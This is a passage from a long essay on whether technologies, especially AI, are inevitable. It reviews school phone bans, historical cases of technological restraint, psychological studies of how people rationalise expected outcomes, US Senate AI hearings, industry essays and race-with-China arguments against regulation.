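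Veramendi also compared the 329 schools with similar schools where few parents had signed. The number of pupils whom schools recorded as having social, emotional or mental health needs was about 8% lower than he would otherwise have expected. Disability claims for children's psychiatric conditions, which a government department decides independently, fell by about 6% in the same areas. The effect was stronger among children aged 5 to 10, most of whom didn't yet have phones, than among those aged 11 to 15. The effects are surprisingly large for a pledge that four-fifths of families at a school might not have signed. Parents who organise a pact may also change other things about their children's lives, and Veramendi had no measure of who delayed buying a phone. The data also cover only two years.

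### School phone bans

A school that locks away every phone spares parents the trouble of organising, because no child misses out on what classmates are doing on theirs, at least until the end of the day. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, found national bans in 24% of countries in June 2023 and in 58%, or 114 education systems, by March 2026, according to Business Today (2026). *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) reports that 22 US states passed laws or policies on phones in schools during 2025 alone, and by November 2026 at least 40 had bans or restrictions. A few governments moved the other way. Saudi Arabia reversed its ban after disability groups objected that some pupils needed phones for medical reasons, according to the World Education Blog's *To ban or not to ban?* (2025).

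The results of earlier studies, most of which Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, review, vary widely.

| Place and year of study | Main results |
|---|---|
| England, 2016 | Higher test scores, especially for low achievers |
| Sweden, 2020 | No effect on school results |
| Spain, 2022 | Higher test scores and less bullying |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | No benefit to mental health |
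| Florida, 2025 | More punishments at first, higher test scores later |
| Norway, 2026 | Less bullying and better grades for girls, but little change on average |
| Rio de Janeiro, 2026 | Higher test scores |

Allcott and colleagues then carried out a much larger study of American schools that made pupils seal their phones in lockable pouches all day. They compared changes in these schools with changes in similar schools that hadn't bought the pouches. Teachers reported that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. In the first year suspensions rose by about 16% and pupils' wellbeing fell, but the rise in suspensions later faded and wellbeing rose above its starting point. Average test scores hardly changed over three years, with slight gains in high schools, most clearly in mathematics, and slight losses in middle schools. The researchers also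 found little effect on attendance, attention in class or online bullying.

In November 2026 a Harvard-led team reported a more hopeful result in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026). They followed about 3.3 million pupils and had each pupil's scores, whereas the earlier team had only school averages. Pouches raised annual progress in reading and mathematics by about 0.01 standard deviations, which they equate to one or two weeks of extra teaching. Fewer pupils also had a year in which their reading fell far behind.

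The two results are closer than the headlines suggested. Barshay (2026) reports in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* that the Harvard team's combined estimate was 0.0087 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues had ruled out average gains above roughly 0.008. A gain of 0.0087 would move a pupil at the national median up by about a third of a percentile point.

The researchers disagree more about whether such gains will accumulate. Thomas Kane, of the Harvard team, argues that a pouch costing about $25 is better value than tutoring that costs thousands of dollars per pupil. A gain of 0.01 every year for ten years would recover about a third of what American 13- and 14-year-olds lost in reading and mathematics between 2013 and 2024. Thomas Dee, one of Allcott's co-authors, says in ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026) that he hopes this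 is right but won't project so far ahead from small estimates covering a few years. His caution seems justified because few schools have had pouches for long, though the Harvard team found some signs that the effect continues after the first year.

Some pupils also evade the restrictions by putting an old phone, or a rock of the right shape, in the pouch and keeping their real phone. Many pupils have school laptops that can show the same videos, and Prinstein and Evans found no published study of a school that both restricted phones and systematically blocked entertainment on its own devices. A study of 21 countries, summarised in IRTIS's *A Ban on Mobile Phones in Schools Is Not a Universal Solution* (2026), linked bans to less distraction but, in several countries, to more disruption in lessons.

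Even a perfectly enforced ban ends when pupils go home. Veramendi notes that the 2025 British study found school restrictions left pupils' total daily screen time almost unchanged. A ban can stop pupils from needing a phone to keep up with their friends at lunch, but parents still have to decide how to handle phone use in the evening.

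## Technologies that were expected but held back

School phone bans restrict a device that most teenagers already own. A harder test for inevitability arguments is technological restraint, which means deciding not to develop or deploy something that seemed possible and valuable, or giving it up. Restraint counts against these arguments only if somebody who could have built the technology had strong reasons to do so. Danger must also have been the real reason for stopping, since nobody thinks people are bound to build expensive machines that work badly. And the restraint has to last, because a pause of a few years may only be a delay.

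### Geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three of these cases in 2023.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | Cause |
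|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by the middle of the century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | In some countries, billions or tens of billions of dollars and thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year | Local protests grew into national movements, accidents alarmed voters, and governments tightened safety rules |
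| Human challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives in total | Ethics boards take the blame for research that goes wrong but get little credit for research that saves lives |

The kind of geoengineering in the table is spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at only $1–10 billion a year. Climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers a year on it until 2006, when the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers tried twice between 2010 and March 2023 to run an outdoor experiment, but neither went ahead. By stopping these tests, opponents have also stopped the method's use, because governments are unwilling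 to use something nobody has tested outdoors.

Fear of side effects seems to be the main reason solar geoengineering has been held back. Putting particles in the stratosphere is cheap, and volcanic eruptions have shown that it cools the Earth. But any one country has less incentive to act than the trillions in total benefit would imply, because that benefit would be spread across the whole world. AI Impacts puts a large country's own net gain at around $10 billion a year. The estimate also depends on how much damage warming will do. Breakthrough Journal's *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering* argues that climate change has so far done only marginal harm to human societies, and doubts that even research is wise.

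Private companies are now challenging the restraint. In April 2022 the startup Make Sunsets launched balloons of sulphur dioxide over Mexico, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley's Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet's Thermostat*. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico still responded by announcing a ban. Stardust, a much better-funded company, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particles. But probably only governments would pay these companies to cool the planet.

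Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours of electricity a year. Heninger estimates that if nuclear reactors replaced coal for a fifth of that and each megawatt-hour cost $20 less, the country would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 early deaths. The $20 saving is doubtful because it assumes that different regulations would make American reactors much cheaper. Gas has also replaced much of the coal since 2010, and replacing gas with nuclear power would save little money and about 2,000 lives.

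Germany is a clearer case because its reactors were already running when the government decided to close them after the Fukushima accident of 2011. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, was $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and again in 2011. France gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, so cost and performance can't fully explain why its neighbours gave up nuclear power.

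Companies in the United States stopped ordering reactors mainly because of cost, which was partly a result of caution. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes this mostly to stricter and constantly changing safety rules, and adds that companies had been learning to build reactors more cheaply until about 1970. As they built fewer, they learned less, and high prices further discouraged building.

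This restraint lasted for decades but is now weakening. In 2025 Belgium repealed its law phasing out nuclear power, and Italy's government approved a bill to allow reactors again. Heinberg (2026), in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, opposes the revival but attributes it to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which has left governments desperate for alternatives to oil, and to investment in small reactors by Bill Gates and Amazon. AI is also contributing to the revival because, according to a JPMorgan report cited in *The axis of US decline*, demand from data centres is improving the economics of small reactors. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue that the effort to power AI is undermining nuclear regulation.

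In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease. Pfizer and Moderna could have made billions of dollars more by finishing their COVID-19 vaccines two months sooner, and 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials. But a 1974 law, passed after American researchers had abused patients, requires ethics boards to approve experiments on people before they begin, and these boards had nothing to gain. They have allowed challenge trials for dozens of diseases, so they slowed the method without ending it. British researchers eventually infected volunteers with COVID-19, but only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

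The estimate of the losses from this delay is shaky. AI Impacts assumes that a challenge trial could have started in July 2020 and taken two months, while the ordinary trials took four. It values the two months saved at $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives in the United States alone. But it also reports that preparing such a trial takes at least eight months. If researchers had begun preparing in January 2020, when they identified the virus, they would have started the trial in September and finished in November, the same month Pfizer published its results. A challenge trial would have saved time only if researchers had shortened the preparation or done some of it before the pandemic.

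### Weapons that governments abandoned

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, covers far more cases in less detail in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). His working list had about 160, though he warned that many needed much more analysis. Some technologies were held back by accident. English investors, for example, neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. False beliefs can evidently hold back a technology as well as advance it.

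By Maas's count, governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. They had a strong incentive to continue, since a bomb could deter an invasion. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The warning may have been what Merton called a suicidal prophecy, because fears like Kennedy's led governments to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Besides the danger, governments stopped because the United States offered to protect its allies and put pressure on those that wanted their own bombs, and because some programmes were too expensive. All these countries gave up a weapon that others already had, so their restraint only limited its spread.

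Nuclear-powered aircraft are weaker evidence that people can choose to hold back a technology. The United States spent about $1 billion on them between 1946 and 1961 and flew a working reactor on a bomber, though the reactor never powered the plane. A crash would have scattered radioactive material, but the crew's shielding was also extremely heavy, and by 1961 long-range missiles could do the same job. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also gave up radiological weapons, which spread radioactive dust without a nuclear explosion. The dust was hard to handle and decayed in storage, so moral objections probably weren't decisive.

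Governments can also promise restraint and cheat. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme.

### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar rules

In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned an experiment with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. He intended to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put off the experiment after colleagues raised fears that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to defer the experiments that most worried the signers. These included giving bacteria genes for toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and inserting DNA from tumour viruses. Researchers seem to have complied.

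The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced it with rules that matched the precautions to the estimated risk. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory, but riskier ones required special rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding, but it began relaxing them within three years as the feared accidents did not happen.

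Scientists had strong incentives to break these rules, because fame and soon a great deal of money depended on being first. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory in England, and failed. That same year, the new company Genentech and its partners built the gene from chemicals, which the rules treated more leniently, and got bacteria to make human insulin. At least one team broke the rules. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco used a DNA carrier that the health institutes hadn't yet approved, and later said they had destroyed the results.

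Danger was plainly the reason for the moratorium, since the method was cheap and worked well. The scientists wanted to make the research safe enough to continue, and most of them depended on the same few public funders. A seven-month delay also did them little harm. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that competitors can agree to wait for rules and then mostly follow them, but it is little help in judging whether they would permanently give up a valuable technology.

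### Human cloning

Human reproductive cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by moving the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Many people expected a cloned baby within a few years. Several doctors said they would try, and in December 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have succeeded but never produced evidence. Nobody is known to have cloned a person.

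Cloning a human would endanger a particular child and mother. Dolly the sheep was the only lamb to result from 277 attempts, and many cloned animals die before birth or soon after it. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, they put 79 embryos into 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy babies. Few doctors would attempt anything similar with women, even where the law allowed it. Many countries have banned reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, and a 2005 United Nations declaration isn't binding. Much of the restraint has therefore come from scientists' own disapproval.

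The incentive to clone people has always been weak, partly because infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, and partly because, as Barnett and colleagues concede, any wider benefits would take decades to appear. But cloning is getting easier, because scientists keep improving it on animals and on embryos they don't intend to implant. Restraint on human cloning may become harder to maintain if the risk to the child falls far enough.

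Editing the genes of embryos is more tempting, because parents might use it to spare their children a disease. Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue genetic changes to humans, even though such changes could make a country more competitive and no international agreement forbids them. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui created gene-edited babies in 2018 and went to prison for it. In 2025, however, the American company Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

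### Mirror bacteria

Scientists are trying to stop mirror bacteria years before anyone can build them. Proteins, DNA and sugars could each exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living cells overwhelmingly use only one. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that human antibodies wouldn't work against such a bacterium, antibiotics might not either, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria might not recognise it. It could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop it.

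Public funders in Europe, the United States and China were paying for work towards mirror life as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating it. One of them, the biologist Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and gave up the project. Ireland reports that no group is now known to be working on one, and that experts think building one would take another 10 to 30 years. But in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the task was getting easier. Laboratories had already made mirror enzymes that can copy mirror DNA.

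A July 2026 US policy bans federal funding for mirror-life research, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Researchers who break the policy can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. No government has yet made mirror-life research illegal. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* notes that the US policy so far covers only federally funded work.

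Scientists clearly held back from building mirror cells because of the danger, since those who had wanted to build them changed their minds when they learned of the risk. They gave up little. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because they last longer in the body, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell. It is harder to decide which related research to restrict. Other biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from scratch, and if they succeed, someone could combine their methods with mirror molecules. The restraint won't be seriously tested until that is possible.

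### Why nobody knows how common restraint is

Maas thinks his survey misses many cases. The weapons that governments built are better known than the ones they rejected, which are obscure or secret. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked, and that governments would have raced to build it if they had thought it could. When electrical engineers never proposed a machine because they knew nobody would fund it, they left no record of the idea.

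Lists of restraint can also be too long, because some technologies were dropped for other reasons. A minister who cancels a failing project would rather call it dangerous than admit to having wasted money. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes airships among the cases it hasn't investigated, but airships were slower than aeroplanes. Maas says that American drivers abandoned electric cars in the early 1900s partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but petrol cars could also go much farther. Failed bans, meanwhile, tend to drop off the list, because people then think of the technology as one that arrived late.

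The best way to tell whether a technology was deliberately held back is to compare people who faced similar costs but had different fears, such as the French and the Germans, or to check whether the decision-makers had a working product when they stopped. Nuclear power in Germany and recombinant DNA are strong cases by either standard, while nuclear-powered aircraft are not.

Holding a technology back can also do great harm. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. The July 2026 policy bans several kinds of pathogen research as well as mirror life, and the American Society for Microbiology objects that it will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks. Huxiu reports that officials had already suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to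 tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

### What made restraint easier, and what AI lacks

Restraint has been easier when people had a substitute, as Barnett and colleagues say of nuclear power. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, chemical companies could also replace the substances that were destroying the ozone layer. Restraint has also been easier when few people could do the work and most of them needed money or permission from the same institutions. Cheating is harder when outsiders can see it, as with nuclear power stations, which are almost impossible to hide.

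Maas adds that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon projects that needed years of uncertain work before earning anything, were controlled by a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. He thinks AI has these features only weakly or not at all. Companies can sell each improvement in AI, as chipmakers could with chips, and several are competing to do so. Maas wrote a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the profits at stake have grown a great deal since. He also finds that AI lacks many of the features that helped countries agree to ban weapons.

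AI Impacts sees two further difficulties in restraining AI. Inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine. Stopping most AI systems would also not be enough if a single one could cause a global catastrophe. The harm from nuclear power, by contrast, grows roughly with the number of reactors, so a country that prevents most of them prevents most of the danger.

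Grace replies that restraint needn't mean giving up something valuable. The whole world avoids eating sand without a treaty, because people know it would do them no good. People would likewise avoid building AI that they expected to destroy them, so the task is to make sure they understand the danger. That would work only if nearly everyone able to build such AI agreed about the danger, and at present they don't.

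Other advocates of restraint rely more on controlling equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) accepts that earlier technologies often had modest short-term benefits, while AI will be extremely useful well before it becomes too dangerous. It therefore proposes that governments prepare in advance the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI worldwide. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes one possible halt, in which governments would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing power, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. People could keep using existing models.

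The plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies on a feature that AI shares with nuclear power. Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so the paper considers monitoring feasible. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing power, so the agreement would also have to restrict research. The paper cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept such limits. However, AI researchers would give up far more than seven months of work, and many of them work for companies whose value depends on the results.

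*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that an agreement between two countries holds only as long as each could still respond in time after discovering that the other had secretly moved ahead. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme for almost two decades without gaining a decisive advantage over the West, but a country that secretly trained a much more capable AI might gain one within months.

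## How people and lawmakers respond to being told that a technology cannot be stopped

Holding back a technology usually takes a law or an agreement, and lawmakers seldom act without some public support. Being told that nobody can stop a technology could weaken that support in two ways. People might come to like the technology more, because dreading something they can't prevent is unpleasant. Or they might keep disliking it but stop objecting. Psychologists have studied the first reaction for decades, mostly using elections and government policies.

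### Election forecasts and tuition fees

In *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) surveyed 288 people at San Francisco airport, a shopping centre in Palo Alto and Stanford University in the week before the American presidential election of 2000. Each survey began with a forecast, supposedly from experts who had predicted the last four elections to within 1%. The five versions of the forecast ranged from a 51%–43% win for Al Gore to a win for George W. Bush by the same margin. People then rated, from 1 to 9, how desirable each man's election would be.

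Republicans and Democrats both tended to rate a candidate higher when the forecast gave him a better chance of winning. Republicans rated Gore higher as his chances rose and Bush lower as his chances fell. Democrats did much the same, though their ratings of Bush rose only slightly with his chances, and that rise could have been random. The 88 people who belonged to neither party showed no clear shift. Party loyalty still affected ratings far more than the forecast did.

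An election forecast also shows how popular a candidate is, so people might have been following the majority. To rule this out, the researchers told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of a change in tuition fees. Students minded a very large increase less when it seemed more likely, and wanted a very large cut less when it seemed less likely. The odds made no difference to how they rated small changes. As in the election study, people adjusted their preferences only when they had something at stake.

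If the same is true of AI, forecasts should most affect people who expect AI to change their lives. But the researchers asked only how desirable an outcome was. They didn't measure whether anyone became less likely to vote, or whether any student would have protested less against higher fees.

### Certain, nearly certain and already here

Other psychologists had found the opposite reaction, called reactance, in which people value something more when somebody tries to take it away. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, proposed that the reaction depends on whether the restriction is certain. They had 76 students read that lower speed limits would make cities safer. Some also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and others that it would do so if most officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with students who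 read only about safety, those told the change was certain liked it more, and those told it was likely tended to like it less. Both effects came from the students who drove often.

The second experiment, with 258 Americans, concerned a ban on using a phone while driving. People who read that the ban was certain said using a phone at the wheel mattered less to them, while those who read that there was a small chance of officials voting it down said it mattered more. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India, so people weren't just assuming that a law without opponents must be a good one.

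These results suggest that "inevitable" and "almost certain" could have opposite effects. People told that AI will very probably replace most office workers might resist, while people told that nothing can prevent it might accept it, provided they believe the claim. Many won't believe it, because a public argument about whether to slow AI is a sign that the matter isn't settled.

The results are hard to reconcile with the earlier tuition study, in which an 80% chance was enough to soften students' views. People may react more strongly against losing a freedom than against losing money. The speed limit experiment was also small, with about 25 students in each group, and the negative reaction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

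In *Inaugurating Rationalization*, Laurin (2018) studied what happens when an expected change takes effect. In San Francisco, she surveyed 29 residents just before a ban on plastic water bottles and 50 others just after it, and the second group viewed the ban more favourably. In Ontario, she asked smokers how much of their smoking they did in places where a new law would soon forbid it. She asked 127 of them again two days before the law took effect, and another 121 two days after. Only the second group changed their answers, saying they had smoked less in those places than they had first reported. The sample sizes come from Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable*.

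The third study is the strongest because Laurin registered her plan in advance and questioned the same 621 Americans about Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January and in the three days after his inauguration. After he took office, people were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about him as more negative. This was true even of people who thought he had performed badly at the ceremony.

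By mid-January everyone knew that Trump would be president, so any effect of expecting it should already have appeared, but acceptance of him still increased when he took office. This suggests that releasing a technology does more to win acceptance than predicting it, which favours companies that launch a product before making the case for it.

The effect should also help people who want to restrict a technology, since two of Laurin's three cases were bans. She says in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that polls about a proposed policy will overestimate how much people will oppose it once it is in force. Lawmakers who think voters would never accept limits on AI may therefore be too pessimistic. But the shift varies by issue. According to the association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, support for abortion rights rose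 in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, while the Court's ruling on same-sex marriage changed attitudes less.

### Experiments about AI

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared support for regulation between people told that AI is inevitable and people told that it isn't. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes the nearest study, a survey experiment by Menon and Zhang. American adults who read about the rapid progress of AI predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their views on policy hardly changed. Menon and Zhang call these beliefs "stubborn". The result suggests that one short message about AI's future may not change many minds about policy. It doesn't settle whether a claim of inevitability would have more effect, because a technology can be close without being unstoppable.

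Other messages have had more effect. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment on 2,142 Americans, in which a positive account of AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulating AI and raised support for subsidies. ScienceBlog describes experiments with about 1,200 people each in Britain and the United States. Participants who imagined a future in which AI destroys more jobs than it creates were less willing to take part in political decisions about AI than those who imagined the reverse. Both groups pictured a definite future, so the difference came from how bad the future was rather than how certain it was. Still, the result suggests that campaigners who use frightening forecasts to rouse people to act may discourage them instead.

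Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff (2026), in *When the Future Feels Foreclosed*, use the term "AI resignation" for the feeling among German pupils aged 15 to 18 that AI was an overpowering force that seemed inevitable and left them with little say over their own future. Their study was qualitative, so it can't show how common the feeling is or whether the pupils would be more politically active without it. Resignation also differs from the effect Kay and colleagues measured, in which partisans came to think better of a likely winner. A resigned teenager may dislike AI as much as ever and do nothing about it. Either reaction would benefit a company that wants to avoid regulation.

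### The Senate's AI hearings

Hearings may show whether claims of inevitability affect lawmakers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages by theme and found three recurring ideas, which were that AI has enormous potential benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are building it in the national interest. Leach says that most of the witnesses came from the technology industry, but the paper's count of ten out of sixteen doesn't match its total of 21.

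William Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said researchers had published the algorithms and anyone could send AI software across the world at the press of a button. This is a good argument against recalling existing software but a weaker one about future models, because training them takes huge numbers of chips, which Nvidia sells.

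Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, saying that "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach presents the senators as taking up ideas that the industry supplied. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked up the phrase from Dally's testimony. The idea was common enough in 2023 that a senator could have heard it almost anywhere.

Leach finds the assumption that AI is inevitable throughout Sam Altman's testimony, though Altman didn't state it. Altman contrasted giving people time to come to terms with the technology with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once, and he didn't include the option of not building it. Believing that AI is coming evidently didn't stop him from asking for regulation. At the same hearing, he proposed that a new government agency license the most capable models, though he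 wanted any new law to spare smaller companies and researchers.

The most important response came from Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair. In March 2023 an open letter had asked AI laboratories to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two of its signatories, Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, testified at the second hearing, where Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared AI to a gold rush, in which everyone was trying to reach the gold, with no rules and few people to enforce the law.

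Leach concludes that belief in inevitability led Blumenthal to think that legislation to slow AI, or even to shape it in any meaningful way, would not happen. This is a fair reading of his view on slowing AI, since he had given up on a pause, but it goes too far on shaping it. His complaint that the gold rush had no rules suggests that he wanted some. In September 2023 he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan that would have required companies to get a licence from an independent body before developing the most advanced models.

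He was also right about the pause, since none of the leading companies stopped for six months. He may have forecast the outcome accurately without affecting it. But a legislature can also reject something that most of its members want because they expect it to fail. Suppose 60 of 100 senators would vote for a pause if they expected it to pass, but none of them wants to annoy a powerful industry by supporting one that will fail. If each expects only 30 votes in favor, they all vote against it, and it fails as they expected. Nothing in the hearings shows that the Senate was in this position in 2023, and most senators may have thought a pause was a bad idea.

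Leach has good evidence that people whose conduct mattered said they believed nobody could slow AI. The test for a self-fulfilling belief also requires showing that the belief changed what they did, for example by finding a senator who dropped a bill after becoming convinced of it.

### Essays and manifestos

Company leaders have also spread the idea in writing. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, coded 14 texts that seven AI executives and investors published between 2017 and 2025. Ten of them combined a vision of an almost perfect future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Because "main" was enough to qualify, some of the ten may not contain an inevitability argument. The texts ranged from the investor Marc Andreessen's two, which were overwhelmingly enthusiastic about technology, to Dario Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's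 safety policy, which leaned strongly the other way.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, and finds that both make AGI seem historically inevitable. The evidence is stronger for Altman, who places an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and sums up years of disputed research and heavy spending as "deep learning worked". Barkett thinks Amodei makes the claim most directly in a passage that is mainly about politics. Amodei writes there that humanity was already heading towards democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency".

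Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, argue that people who fear AI, people who celebrate it and people who criticise its present harms all describe its course as fixed, which leaves governments with fewer options to consider. Their examples only partly fit. Andreessen's manifesto treats regulation as an obstacle to progress, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, wants governments to halt or strictly control it, and the Distributed AI Research Institute says that people can refuse harmful systems. Policy documents are better evidence than a manifesto, because governments can act on what they write. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study of such documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, which found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable.

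Pérez-Urbina and Barkett both say they studied the texts' content, not its effect on readers. An investor or official may have read *The Intelligence Age* and found it unconvincing. According to *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining*, a paper on challenges to these narratives, people often cite AI's inevitability as a reason to adopt it or to prepare for it. Someone who is only preparing for a technology has already stopped asking whether to have it, even though preparing sounds cautious.

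### The race with China and the state laws

Leach notices an apparent contradiction in the industry's Senate testimony. Witnesses described AI as unstoppable, but also as so fragile that strict regulation would stifle it. Both claims can be true if nobody can stop AI worldwide but American law can hold back American companies. Regulation would then leave the technology to another country, usually said to be China. This is the replacement argument applied to a whole country, with the added claim that the replacement would be worse.

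The argument was prominent in a campaign to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most of their own AI regulations for ten years. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples of supporters' arguments for this moratorium. The head of a technology trade group called it "important in the race against China". A lobbyist said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to "saddle AI developers with European style regulations". Vice President JD Vance worried that if America paused to work on safety, Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

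Supporters of the moratorium also had arguments that didn't depend on a race or on inevitability. Without a national standard, a company might have to follow fifty different sets of rules, which is easier for Google than for a start-up. A large state such as California can also in effect set policy for the whole country, although people elsewhere can't vote there. These are reasonable arguments for a federal law, but weaker ones for the moratorium, which would have suspended state rules for a decade without replacing them with federal ones.

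Anyone making the argument about China also needs to estimate how much a state law would slow American companies. Requiring them to publish a safety plan would cost very little compared with what they spend on data centres, while requiring them to get a licence before training a model might delay them by months. Talk of a race makes it easy to treat the two rules as equally dangerous.

Arbel and Tokson object that this race has no finish line, because a military lead lasts only until the other side catches up. The leader could prevent that only by using its lead to disable its rival permanently, which would mean attacking a country at peace. They accept that an American lead is worth having, but lawmakers weigh technological leadership against harm when they regulate medicines, cars and power stations, and they see no reason to treat AI differently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025)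 adds that the same story has reduced international efforts to "toothless statements of principle".

Their case is strongest against the view that every regulation is a surrender. It is weaker on how long a lead could last, since they acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and advanced chip-printing machines have stayed ahead for decades. Alexander thought a short lead could be decisive only if AI rapidly improved itself, and they expect diminishing returns to limit how far AI can speed up its own improvement.

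They call the race a "hyperstition", or self-fulfilling prophecy, because each country takes the other's investment as a threat. They also suggest that the race may give companies "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. If so, the belief would be a pretext, and giving it up wouldn't make the companies more careful.

Some of the best evidence that belief in inevitability guides decisions comes from the executive branch rather than Congress, because an order changes what people do, while a senator's remark at a hearing may not. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to bring AI into a range of military systems, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". But he might have given the same order without a rival in mind, because armies want useful weapons.

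### What legislators did and what the public wanted

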